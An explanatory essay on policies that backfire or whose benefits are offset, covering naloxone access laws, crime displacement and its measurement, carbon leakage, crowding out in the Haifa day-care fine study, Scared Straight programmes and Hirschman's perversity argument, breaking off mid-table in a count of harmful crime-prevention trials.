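The drug naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. Many American states have passed laws to make it easier to get, for instance by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), Doleac and Mukherjee estimated the effects of these laws by using the different dates on which they took effect. They found more opioid-related emergency visits, more theft and no reduction in deaths overall, and estimated a 14 per cent rise in deaths in the Midwest. Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?* quotes their explanation that each use had become less risky but "the number of uses increases enough that we find no net effect". On these estimates, the offset share was about 1 overall, and the laws backfired in the Midwest. The published version, *The Effects of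 Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), kept the main findings but also stressed that naloxone had an important role in reducing harm.

Doleac and Mukherjee proposed two ways in which naloxone access laws could increase opioid abuse. Users might take more risks because an overdose was less likely to kill them, and people whom naloxone saved would live to use drugs again. Only the first is risk compensation. A man who survives an overdose in March and has another in June adds an emergency visit without taking more risks than before. If the June overdose kills him, naloxone has delayed his death without adding to the number of deaths. Emergency visits can also rise because bystanders are advised to call an ambulance after giving naloxone, which can wear off before the opioid does. A rise in emergency visits is therefore weak evidence of riskier drug use.

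In *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2019), Rees, Sabia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about deaths. They found that access laws were associated with 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid-related deaths between 1999 and 2014. They saw no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers, though that measure excludes heroin and illegally made fentanyl.

Health Affairs' *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018) argues that Doleac and Mukherjee measured key variables poorly and did not rule out other causes. Fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin, was spreading through parts of the Midwest at about the time the laws came in and would have raised deaths there anyway. Doleac and Mukherjee had suggested that the laws themselves encouraged its use. A law could also fail to reduce deaths because it barely changed the supply of naloxone, even if no user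 took more risks. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) shows a clear rise in insurance claims for naloxone where states adopted access laws after the arrival of Narcan, an easy-to-use nasal spray.

In the most damaging criticism, *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) reported that they had misdated laws, used internet search data whose origin he could not verify, and miscalculated statistical significance. After correcting these problems, he found that the laws did not increase opioid-related emergency admissions. This undercuts the main evidence for riskier use, but it does not establish how many lives the laws saved.

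It is easier to imagine riskier behaviour reversing the benefit of naloxone laws than that of seat belts. If a law would cut deaths by 10 per cent with unchanged behaviour, an 11 per cent rise in equally dangerous overdoses would cancel the benefit. Only data can show whether such a rise occurs, and the data now give little support to the claim that naloxone makes people more reckless.

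## Displacement

Displacement is the movement of an unwanted activity to another place, time, method or person. Unlike seat belts and naloxone, which change how dangerous an activity is, a police patrol tries to stop an activity in one setting, and people may respond by moving it to another.

Criminologists have studied displacement more than other researchers have. Suppose police start patrolling the streets around a railway station where thieves steal bicycles. In *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, Carvalho and Guerra (2025) list six things that can change in response.

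| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | The thief goes to the next station |
| Time | He waits until the patrol has left |
| Target | He steals scooters instead |
| Method | He loads locked bicycles into a van instead of cutting the locks in the street |
| Offence | He takes up shoplifting |
| Offender | Police arrest him, and another thief takes over |

Most of these changes also shift the loss to someone else, such as commuters at the next station. Outside crime, who bears the loss may be the only thing that changes, as when helping one job seeker means another doesn't get a job.

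Whether displacement reduces the benefit depends on the goal. If a shopkeeper fits a steel shutter and the burglar breaks in next door instead, she still has fewer break-ins at her own shop, but a mayor who wants less crime in the city has gained nothing.

Movement alone cannot make a policy backfire. If patrols stop 30 thefts, at most 30 can move elsewhere, so the offset share cannot exceed 1. Total harm rises only if the activity becomes more frequent or more harmful after it moves, for instance if the next station has no cameras and a thief can take two bicycles in the time he used to need for one. Displacement can also leave people better off, for instance if 100 burglaries are replaced by 100 picked pockets, which do less harm.

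### Why neighbouring streets mislead

An obvious way to evaluate the patrols is to compare the station with nearby streets without patrols. Suppose each area had 100 thefts a year. The patrols cut thefts at the station to 70, but 10 of those 30 thefts move next door, where the count rises to 110. The station now has 40 fewer thefts than its neighbour, although the two areas together have only 20 fewer than before. The comparison counts the 10 displaced thefts twice, once as a fall at the station and once as a rise next door.

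The comparison can also understate the patrols' benefit. If they scare thieves away from the neighbouring streets too, and thefts there fall to 90, the gap between the areas is only 20, although total thefts have fallen by 40. The comparison therefore makes the patrols look twice as effective when they push thefts into the neighbouring streets as when they reduce thefts there.

Evaluators can correct this by using three areas: the patrolled one, a buffer zone where displaced crime would probably appear, and a control area too far away for either effect to reach. The buffer doesn't have to be a ring around the patrolled area. *Be alert to unexpected benefits*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of thefts from cars in Charlotte, North Carolina, where a railway line running through several car parks made stealing easier. An evaluator there should look for displacement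 in another car park further down the line as well as in adjacent ones, and choose control sites away from the railway.

An intervention can affect even distant controls. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, police guarded Jewish institutions around the clock. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car theft fell sharply on the guarded blocks, with little effect beyond them. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that posting the guards may have changed policing across the city. If the guards came from other blocks and thefts there rose as a result, comparing the two would overstate how much guarding a block reduced theft.

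Researchers can also correct for displacement by varying the share of eligible people who are offered a programme, with nobody offered it in some towns, half in others and everyone in the rest. They then compare people who missed out in the half-treated towns with people in the towns that had no programme. If the first group does worse, the programme has probably harmed them.

### The weighted displacement quotient

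The criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a measure of how much crime has moved, relative to how much the intervention prevented. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as

quotient = (D₂/C₂ − D₁/C₁) ÷ (R₂/C₂ − R₁/C₁)

Here R is the number of crimes in the treated area, D the number in the buffer zone and C the number in the control area, before (1) and after (2) the intervention. In the station example, with a control area that has 200 thefts in both years, the quotient is

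(110/200 − 100/200) ÷ (70/200 − 100/200) = 0.05 ÷ −0.15 = −0.33

Thefts displaced to the buffer zone offset a third of the gain. If the planned benefit is the reduction in thefts in the treated area, the quotient always equals the negative of the offset share. The table shows how the quotient changes with the number of thefts in the buffer zone.

| Thefts in the buffer zone, after | Quotient | Thefts prevented overall | Result |
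|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.33 | 40 | Benefit spreads |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | No movement |
| 110 | −0.33 | 20 | A third of the gain moves |
| 130 | −1 | 0 | All of it moves |
| 140 | −1.33 | −10 | Perverse outcome |

Dividing by the control counts adjusts for trends that affect the whole city. If thefts in the control area had risen from 200 to 220, the buffer zone's rise from 100 to 110 would match the trend. The quotient would be zero, and the patrols would have prevented 40 thefts at the station.

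The quotient can detect displacement only into the buffer zone, so it will miss thieves who have moved to a station across town. It is also unreliable when the intervention has had little effect. If thefts at the station fell only from 100 to 98 and thefts in the buffer zone happened to rise by 10, the quotient would be −5, even though preventing two thefts could not have displaced ten.

### Benefits that spread

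In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks or lighting to make crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 102 evaluations had checked for displacement or for benefits spreading to places or targets the measure did not cover, with 574 checks in all. The reviewers found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and signs of spreading benefits in 27 per cent. These figures are rough because the coders recorded only whether the data were "consistent with" either effect.

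Reviews of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets with the most crime, are at least as encouraging. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) gathered 65 studies containing 78 tests. Sixty-two of the tests found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder, and the surrounding areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. A review of interventions in larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), found no significant overall movement of crime or spread of benefits.

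Benefits may spread because offenders do not know where the patrols stop. Other offenders may give up because the alternatives are too much trouble. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. The next street may also lack whatever made the first one attractive. Braga and colleagues describe a drug market on a badly lit corner with a derelict building for hiding the drugs and a main road that brings customers, a combination that few other corners have.

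Most of this evidence concerns movement to nearby places. Guerette and Bowers found that only 5 per cent of studies had checked whether crime moved to another time. Carvalho and Guerra checked this in Fortaleza, Brazil, where police set up 3,423 surprise roadblocks in 2012 and 2013, each lasting five or six hours. Violent crime in the area fell by 35 per cent during a roadblock and rose by 6 per cent just after it ended. Two to three days later it was lower than usual, which cancelled the rise. They also found no displacement to blocks within 1.5 km. They suggest that the roadblocks worked partly because nobody could predict the next one, so a thief who waited for the police to leave could not be sure that the street was safe.

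### The Bogotá experiment

The largest experiment on hot spots policing gave a less encouraging result. In 2016 the city of Bogotá selected 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime, each running from one intersection to the next. It randomly assigned 756 of them to extra patrols, which raised police time from 92 to about 169 minutes a day for eight months. Another part of the experiment assigned 201 segments to better street lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 of these also got the patrols. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effects on the treated streets and on streets within 250 metres of them.

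| Reported crimes over eight months | Estimated change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| On treated streets | −101 | – |
| On nearby streets | +914 | – |
| All crime, net | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime, net | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime, net | −177 | −894 to +347 |

At face value, the interventions raised crime in the city by about 2 per cent. They prevented 101 crimes and added 914 elsewhere, an offset share of 9. Displacement can explain at most 101 of the 914, because an intervention cannot move more crimes than it prevents. The rest must come from chance or some other cause. The officers' absence from other streets is an unlikely cause, since each street lost only about a minute of patrol time a day.

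The estimate for nearby streets is so uncertain because it multiplies a small effect by more than 52,000 streets. The patrols seemed to add about one crime for every 60 of those streets. Typical studies of hot spots policing have fewer than 30 treated places and could easily miss an effect that small, whether it raised or lowered crime.

The experiment provides better evidence about total crime. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), the published version, rules out a fall of more than 2 per cent across the city, so the mayor did not get the large reduction he wanted. Some evidence also suggested that property crime had moved while violent crime had not. The difference between the two was clearer than either change alone, but it also fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief deterred on one street will still want money and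 may steal on another, while someone kept from a fight may calm down.

### Job seekers in France

Displacement can also occur when nobody breaks a law. From 2007, the French government paid private agencies to give intensive help to graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. An adviser met each client weekly and searched for suitable vacancies.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, evaluated the programme by varying its intensity. They randomly assigned 235 local job markets to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible graduates offered help, and then chose the individuals at random. J-PAL's *Job placement and displacement* gives the results after eight months:

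- Graduates who were offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than those in the same areas who were not.
- Graduates in those areas who were not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have it than graduates in areas without the programme.

The net gain for those offered help was therefore only 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An ordinary trial within each area would have shown a gain of 2.5 points, the same error as in the comparison of neighbouring streets. After twelve months, even the gap between the two groups had disappeared.

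These figures seem to imply that the programme reduced employment. In a town with 1,000 eligible graduates, half of whom were offered help, two more of that half would find work, but about ten fewer of the others would. The estimated loss of 2.1 points has a wide margin of error, though, and the true loss is probably smaller, because a graduate who gets a job can take it from only one rival. If helped graduates were taking jobs from the others, untreated graduates should also have done worse where more of their rivals had help. Crépon and colleagues could not show this, though they thought their sample might have been too small to detect it. But some of the losses may have fallen on less educated job seekers, whom they could not track. They concluded that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

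The losses were concentrated where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive markets, graduates without help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find long-term work. This fits a model in which employers do not add enough vacancies to match the extra job searching, so a better application mostly changes who gets the job. Where employers do add vacancies, helping one person need not hurt another. An evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people found no significant harm to ineligible people.

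### Carbon leakage

If one country makes its factories pay for their emissions, production may move to countries that do not. Carbon leakage is the change in emissions that a climate policy causes elsewhere, usually expressed as a share of the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 million tonnes and emissions abroad rise by 27 million as a result, the leakage rate and the offset share are both 27 per cent.

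*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Regulated firms may lose customers to foreign rivals or build their next factory abroad. As with economy-wide rebound, lower demand for coal and oil may make them cheaper for everyone else. Leakage can also be negative, if firms develop cleaner technology that spreads abroad.

Emissions can easily grow when a policy displaces them. Suppose a carbon price closes a steelworks that emitted 100 tonnes a day. If a foreign plant replaces 80 per cent of its output but emits one and a half times as much per tonne of steel, emissions abroad rise by 120 tonnes a day, and the policy increases total emissions by 20.

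Forecasts for whole trading schemes are less alarming. In 25 modelling studies that Chen and colleagues compared, leakage rates ranged from −8 to 90 per cent and averaged 27. Studies of schemes in operation have found that firms moved some investment out of regulated areas in Europe and China, but their results on trade in goods are mixed. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used data on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 per cent, but very high rates in a few industries and countries raised the average to 14. These estimates cover only leakage through trade, so they omit any emissions that cheaper coal and oil cause abroad.

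### When to expect displacement

Displacement is most likely when people can move easily, the alternative is nearly as good as the original, and total demand for the activity is fixed.

Drunk drivers can easily change routes. In an Indian experiment that Blattman and colleagues cite, drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. A steel company cannot move a plant overnight, but it can choose where to build the next one. Displacement depends as much on how good the alternative is as on how easy it is to reach. One stolen phone is worth about as much as another, so a phone thief loses little by changing streets, but a man who wants to hurt a particular rival gains nothing by attacking a stranger.

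When demand is fixed, someone else will fill any gap an intervention creates. If police arrest a drug dealer, his customers look for another, and Blattman and colleagues cite evidence from Mexico that stricter enforcement moved trafficking to neighbouring municipalities. In a French town with few vacancies, the number of jobs is nearly fixed, so when one graduate finds work, another often misses out. By contrast, when police prevent a fight outside a bar, they don't leave an unmet demand for fights.

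Given these conditions, covering the alternatives as well should reduce displacement. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the leakage rate was nearly 5 percentage points lower for each additional tenth of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. Which countries join also matters. In one model, leakage from European climate policy through lost competitiveness was 28 per cent if Europe acted without China and 3 per cent if China took part.

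## Interventions that weaken motives or provoke resistance

Police patrols move thieves by making some streets riskier than others, but an intervention can also change behaviour through what people think it means. A parent who has to pay for being late may decide that she can buy the right to be late, and a teenager sent by a court on a course for delinquents may conclude that adults expect him to become a criminal. Economists call it crowding out when a payment or penalty weakens a person's own motive to act. Psychologists call it reactance when people resist what they see as an attempt to restrict their freedom. Reactance is one form of what Sieber called provocation.

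### Titmuss on paid blood

The idea of crowding out owes much to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), by the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss. He compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, which relied mostly on paid donors. He argued that paid donors have a reason to hide diseases that would disqualify them, that a paid system wastes more blood and costs more per unit, and that payment leaves people less free to give out of concern for others.

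*Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) notes that Titmuss did not predict a fall in the amount of blood, although many writers believe he did. He did cite a Soviet survey in which only 72 per cent of donors said they would keep giving if the payments stopped. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because some of the other 28 per cent may never have wanted to give blood without payment.

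His book influenced policy anyway. In 1975 the World Health Assembly urged countries to rely on unpaid donors, though by 2006 only 49 of 124 countries surveyed had made this their standard.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini studied in *A Fine is a Price* (2000). Each centre had about 35 children and closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

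For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. The money went to the owner and the teacher got nothing extra, so lateness bothered her as much as before. At the start of week 17, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

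| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine cancelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that fined parents and fell slightly at the others, so the fine seems to have added about nine late arrivals a week at each centre that imposed it. The fine backfired in the strict sense, and cancelling it did not bring lateness back down.

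### Doubts about the data

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found this hard to believe. The blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaint that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he "was not allowed to talk with the teachers". The post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) quotes another critic, Nick Brown, who doubts the study because the number of children at each centre never changed in 20 weeks. Brown's objection is weaker, because the paper gives only one figure per centre, which may be enrolment.

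In a preliminary draft, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) listed seven centres with the fine, and at one of them lateness stayed at about six arrivals a week throughout. That centre is missing from the published table. In the published paper, they explain that two of the original twelve centres had incomplete records, whereas the draft mentioned only one. Leaving the centre out made the effect look larger and more uniform, but with it included, average lateness still nearly doubles, from 7.8 to 14.9 arrivals a week.

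Gneezy and Rustichini later repeated the experiment with ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they recorded each family's delays, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a draft, reported that lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest in families that had often been late before. The repeated result makes a fluke less likely, but the same two researchers ran both studies.

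Readers of the 2024 post also discussed an online survey of Americans about how they would respond to the day-care fine. Most said they would be late less often and would go back to their old habits once the fine ended. These answers contradict the Haifa results only if people can predict their own behaviour.

### Price or news

Gneezy and Rustichini proposed several explanations but concluded that they could not tell from their data which was right. According to the price explanation, parents had seen the teacher who waited as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse. On this account, the fine turned her help into a service, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like.

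The news explanation, which does not involve guilt, is that parents took the 10-shekel fine to be the worst the centre would do. Before the fine was announced, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled their child.

Suppose arriving half an hour late is worth 15 shekels to a father, but his guilt about the teacher is as unpleasant as losing 20. He comes on time. If the 10-shekel fine reduces his guilt to the equivalent of 2 shekels, the fine and the guilt add up to only 12, so he comes late. When the centre cancels the fine, his guilt does not return to its old level, so only the equivalent of 2 shekels deters him. A fine of more than 13 shekels would have kept him punctual.

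The same figures fit the news explanation. If he had feared a 1 in 100 chance of losing a place worth 2,000 shekels to him, the expected cost would also have been 20 shekels. If he concludes from the fine that the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected cost falls to 2 shekels. Strictly speaking, only the price explanation describes crowding out, because the father's fear of expulsion was not a desire to be considerate.

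The news explanation accounts more easily for why parents kept arriving late after the fine ended, since they would not forget what they had learned about the centre. Under the price explanation, the teacher's help was a favour again, so parents should have become more careful. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why they didn't.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that money changes the meaning of a task. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and then gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. Nobody faced a sanction, so participants could not have learned anything about one from the offer.

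A day-care centre could test the two explanations by stating in the contract that a child will lose its place after, say, ten late pickups. Parents would then learn nothing about the centre's strictness from a fine introduced later. If lateness still rose, the price explanation would be more likely. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the fine only showed parents that the centre was lenient, the centre can threaten a heavier penalty for repeat offenders, but if parents now see the extra time as something they buy rather than a favour, appealing to their consideration for the teacher might work better.

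### Rewards for blood donors

If small payments generally weakened motives this much, rewards should reduce blood donation. Experiments with real donors have mostly found that they don't, although surveys and laboratory studies suggested they would. The economist Mario Macis wrote for the World Bank that he, Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim had reviewed field studies of 19 rewards, from T-shirts to a paid day off work, and found that 18 increased donations. The studies that examined safety found no sign that the blood was less usable.

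Niza and colleagues, by contrast, pooled five randomized comparisons and concluded that rewards had no effect on whether people gave blood. The odds of donating were 22 per cent higher with a reward, but the margin of error ran from 9 per cent lower to 63 per cent higher, so the estimate is also compatible with a substantial increase. Only two of the studies they reviewed measured the quality of the blood. One found no effect, and in the other a free cholesterol test slightly raised the share of donations that had to be rejected. Neither review found evidence that rewards reduce the supply.

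Part of the apparent gain from rewards can be displacement, which has nothing to do with motives. *Will There Be Blood* (2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that rewards increased donations, but that many of the additional donors had left neighbouring drives that offered no rewards.

Some Chinese provinces gave frequent donors privileges instead of cash, including free bus travel and free outpatient consultations. According to BMJ Group's *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries* (2026), donations were 3.5 per cent higher by the end of the second year and 7.7 per cent higher by the end of the fifth, while the share of eligible donors did not change significantly. The five-year figure is less certain because only Zhejiang had offered the privileges for five years when the data ended in 2018.

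Macis suggests that donors may see a T-shirt as a thank-you rather than a wage. He also notes that people are poor judges of how they respond to rewards. Free cholesterol tests were among the most popular rewards in surveys, yet they were the only one of the 19 that had no effect. People in the blood research expected rewards to discourage them, but the rewards mostly didn't. In the day-care research, people thought a fine would make them punctual, but the parents in Haifa arrived later. A forecaster who relies on what people say they would do can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well an intervention will work.

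### Frightening teenagers

"Scared Straight" programmes try to deter young offenders, and teenagers who seem likely to offend, by taking them on prison visits to meet inmates and see what life inside is like. A 1999 documentary presented the approach as a success because many of the teenagers from an earlier film had not gone on to offend. But many teenagers who get into trouble stop anyway, so the film could not show what the visit had achieved.

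*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine controlled American experiments, with 946 participants, on prison visits meant to deter young people from crime. It concluded that the visits did more harm than doing nothing. *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary of the review, reports that they multiplied the odds of offending by between 1.6 and 1.7. If 40 per cent of teenagers would have offended without a visit, 52 or 53 per cent would offend after one.

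The experiments compared teenagers who went with teenagers who did not, so they do not show why the visits did harm. Participants may have wanted to prove that the inmates had not frightened them, which would be reactance. They may have befriended other delinquents on the trip. Or they may have taken the invitation as a sign that adults already saw them as future convicts. That would fit labelling theory, which holds that treating people officially as offenders changes how they see themselves and how others treat them, and so leads them to offend more.

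Labelling is hard to test, because the police mostly arrest people who were already getting into trouble. *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency* compared British twins to reduce this problem. Young people who had spent a night in jail or prison reported about 3.6 more delinquent acts at age 18 than those who had not. Between identical twins, the gap was about 1.8, so roughly half of the original difference reflected genes and family background. Some of the remaining gap may also have existed before the arrest, if the jailed twin was already more delinquent.

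The review *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice and therapeutic interventions* reports repeated findings that juvenile court itself appears to make offending worse. It attributes this partly to labelling and stigma and partly to practical consequences of a sentence, such as missed schooling and time spent with other offenders.

### The Cambridge-Somerville study

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study tried to help boys by giving them counsellors. From 1939, researchers matched boys in pairs by background and character and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The final sample had 253 pairs, and the help lasted about five years on average. Decades later, Joan McCord found that the boys who got help had worse health and had offended more often than the boys who didn't. Because a coin toss decided who got help, these results are hard to dismiss as differences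 that existed from the start.

McCord had suggested that the harm came from a clash of values or from disappointment when the help ended. In 1999 she, Thomas Dishion and François Poulin pointed out that it was concentrated among boys whom the programme had sent to summer camp more than once, which suggests that the boys had picked up bad habits from one another. Staff did not choose the campers at random, so this explanation is less certain than the overall result. If it is right, the study is closer to the English youth programme that brought risk-taking teenagers together than to the cases of labelling, and a planner could have kept the counsellors and dropped the camps.

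### Corrections that rarely backfire

For several years, many people believed that fact-checking provoked a similar resistance. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described an experiment in which students read a mock news article about the Iraq War. Some versions added that investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe Iraq had had such weapons than conservatives who didn't read it. The finding became famous as the "backfire effect".

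Later studies seldom found a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and reported in 2019 that none reliably backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. By 2021 Nyhan himself was arguing that backfire was very rare and that a more serious problem was how quickly the benefit of a correction wore off.

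### When the motive outweighs the incentive

A payment or fine that weakens people's existing motives backfires only if it removes more motivation than it adds. This is most likely when the sum is small, because the loss seems to come from mentioning money at all. In an Argentine field experiment by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, the more valuable rewards brought in more blood donors, while the smaller ones neither attracted donors nor drove them away. Gneezy and Rustichini noted that many American day-care centres charge much higher fines, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents, but they had not collected data on this.

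People with a strong motive have more of it to lose. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, an experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors, Goette and Stutzer found that offering lottery tickets worked best on the less motivated. The evidence is mixed, however, since Niza and colleagues saw no such difference between previous donors and people who had never given.

Prison visits are an extreme case because they add almost no incentive. The penalty for stealing a car is the same before and after the visit, so even a little defiance or bad company can outweigh whatever the teenagers learn about prison.

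The Haifa results also complicate the usual advice to try a policy on a small scale first. A council that tests a low fine for watering on the wrong day may find that residents start to treat it as a fee. If they go on doing so after the trial, the trial will have left the council worse off, and the council can no longer use those residents to learn how a higher fine would have worked from the start.

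## How common perverse outcomes are

The cases of parents who arrived late in Haifa and teenagers on prison visits show that well-meant interventions can backfire, but not how often, because researchers and journalists notice such cases when something has gone wrong. The economist Albert Hirschman suspected that opponents of reform greatly overstate how often reforms backfire. The economist Thomas Sowell and other market-oriented writers, however, argue that governments routinely overlook how people will respond.

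### Hirschman's three arguments

In a 1988 lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman identified three stock arguments against civil rights, wider voting rights and the welfare state. He expanded the lecture into a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, in 1991.

- **Perversity:** the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve.
- **Futility:** the reform will change nothing that matters.
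- **Jeopardy:** the reform will endanger something valuable that people already have, such as individual liberty.

A critic of the sprinkler rule could make three arguments. The perversity argument is that residents will use more water than before, which implies an offset share above 1. The futility argument is that they will use as much as before, which implies a share of about 1. The jeopardy argument is that the rule will save water but take away residents' freedom to look after their own gardens. Because this argument concerns a side effect, it can be right even if the rule saves all the water the council planned.

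One of Hirschman's examples is poor relief. In 1833 the English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws the "arch-creator of distress", because he thought help for the poor encouraged idleness. A year later, Parliament acted on this argument and restricted relief to workhouses, which it made harsh enough to keep people away. The cruelty of the new system led to riots, and Hirschman thought it discredited the perversity argument in England for a long time. But in 1984 the American writer Charles Murray made much the same case against modern welfare.

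Hirschman gave several reasons to think that perversity is rarer than its proponents claim:

- Critics find it awkward to attack a popular goal, so they endorse the goal and say that the reform will defeat it.
- Predicting a reversal makes the critic look more perceptive than the planners.
- Unintended effects can be welcome or negligible, and harmful ones usually cancel only part of the benefit.
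- Governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a reversal and correcting it.

People can make true claims for bad reasons, so the critics' motives do not settle whether they are right. Hirschman's view that side effects tend to offset only part of an intervention's benefit is more relevant, but he supported it with plausible examples rather than a count of cases. He doubted that careless driving would outweigh the benefit of seat belts, and later evidence supports this. He also noted that hardly anyone would blind himself to qualify for a disability benefit.

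Hirschman came across the perversity argument in Colombia, where a 1936 land reform was supposed to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, the reform had led landowners to evict their tenants instead. Hirschman became suspicious because both conservatives and radicals repeated this claim automatically, and he disputed it after studying the historical record.

Later writers have found the same arguments in other debates. Driver, in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, shows that mainstream opponents of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 used all three. Faust (2025), in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, searched the records of the US Congress for the phrase "unintended consequences". It appeared fewer than 100 times in each two-year Congress until the 1990s, but more than 1,000 times in 2007–2008 and again in 2009–2010. Both parties used it, though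 Faust thinks conservatives and business groups did so most consistently. The count doesn't measure how often the argument was right.

### The case that planners neglect responses

FEE's *Applied Economics* (2010), a review of Sowell's book of that name, sets out the premises of his argument:

- People change their behaviour when costs and rewards change.
- Voters and officials bear little of the cost of a bad policy, so they have little reason to find out how people will respond.
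- The benefits of a policy often come quickly and the harms late, when it is hard to trace them to their cause.

For example, a city that raises taxes on profitable companies gets the money at once. Over the following years, some companies cut jobs or leave, and others decide not to come. Sowell calls considering only the immediate revenue "stage one" thinking.

Kevin Corcoran made a stronger claim on Econlib in 2024. He imagined being locked in a medical warehouse with a sick stranger and no medical training. Since there are more ways to harm a body than to heal it, any drug he chose would probably make the patient worse. He thought policymakers were in a similar position, except for a few basic measures he compared to first aid, such as protecting property and prohibiting violent crime.

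Sowell's premises give good reason to expect governments to overestimate benefits. They do not imply that most policies backfire, because a planner who ignores a rebound of 30 per cent will still save energy, though less than expected. Corcoran's analogy would support a stronger conclusion, but it treats policies as if officials picked them nearly at random, whereas a council that limits sprinklers has at least chosen a measure that directly saves water.

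Most examples in this literature are also not reversals. Rob Norton's encyclopedia entry on Econlib describes American quotas on steel imports, which helped steel companies but had the harmful side effect of making steel more expensive for carmakers. His example of oil spill laws is closer to a reversal. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, many coastal states made tanker operators liable for unlimited damages. Shell began hiring independent ships instead of sending its own, and specialists feared that careless operators would take over the trade. Norton concludes that the risk of spills probably increased, but he gives no figures for spills before and after the laws.

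Sowell's evidence often doesn't show what would have happened without the policy. According to Reason's *Blurred Vision*, he argued that American poverty and teenage pregnancy had been falling before the government introduced programmes against them, and later rose. Defenders of the poverty programmes replied that things would have been even worse without them. Sowell treated this as an evasion, but it may have been true, and comparing trends before and after the programmes cannot rule it out. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2026), Sowell himself complained that people who want government to act seldom compare what happens when it does with what happens when it does not. Faust, who is far more sympathetic to regulation, also thinks a warning of unintended consequences is worth little without evidence about the particular policy.

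### What counts of trials show

The best count of perverse outcomes comes from crime prevention. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) examined 15 systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question according to fixed rules. The reviews covered 574 evaluations of programmes for individuals and families, with 645 separate effects on offending.

| Effect on offending | Number | Share |
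|---|---|---|
| Significant reduction | 232 | 36.0% |
| No significant difference | 391 | 60.6% |
| Significant increase | 22 | 3.4% |

About one evaluation in 26 therefore found harm, but the rate varied greatly between types of programme.

| Programme | Evaluations | Evaluations that found harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight prison visits | 7 | 2 |
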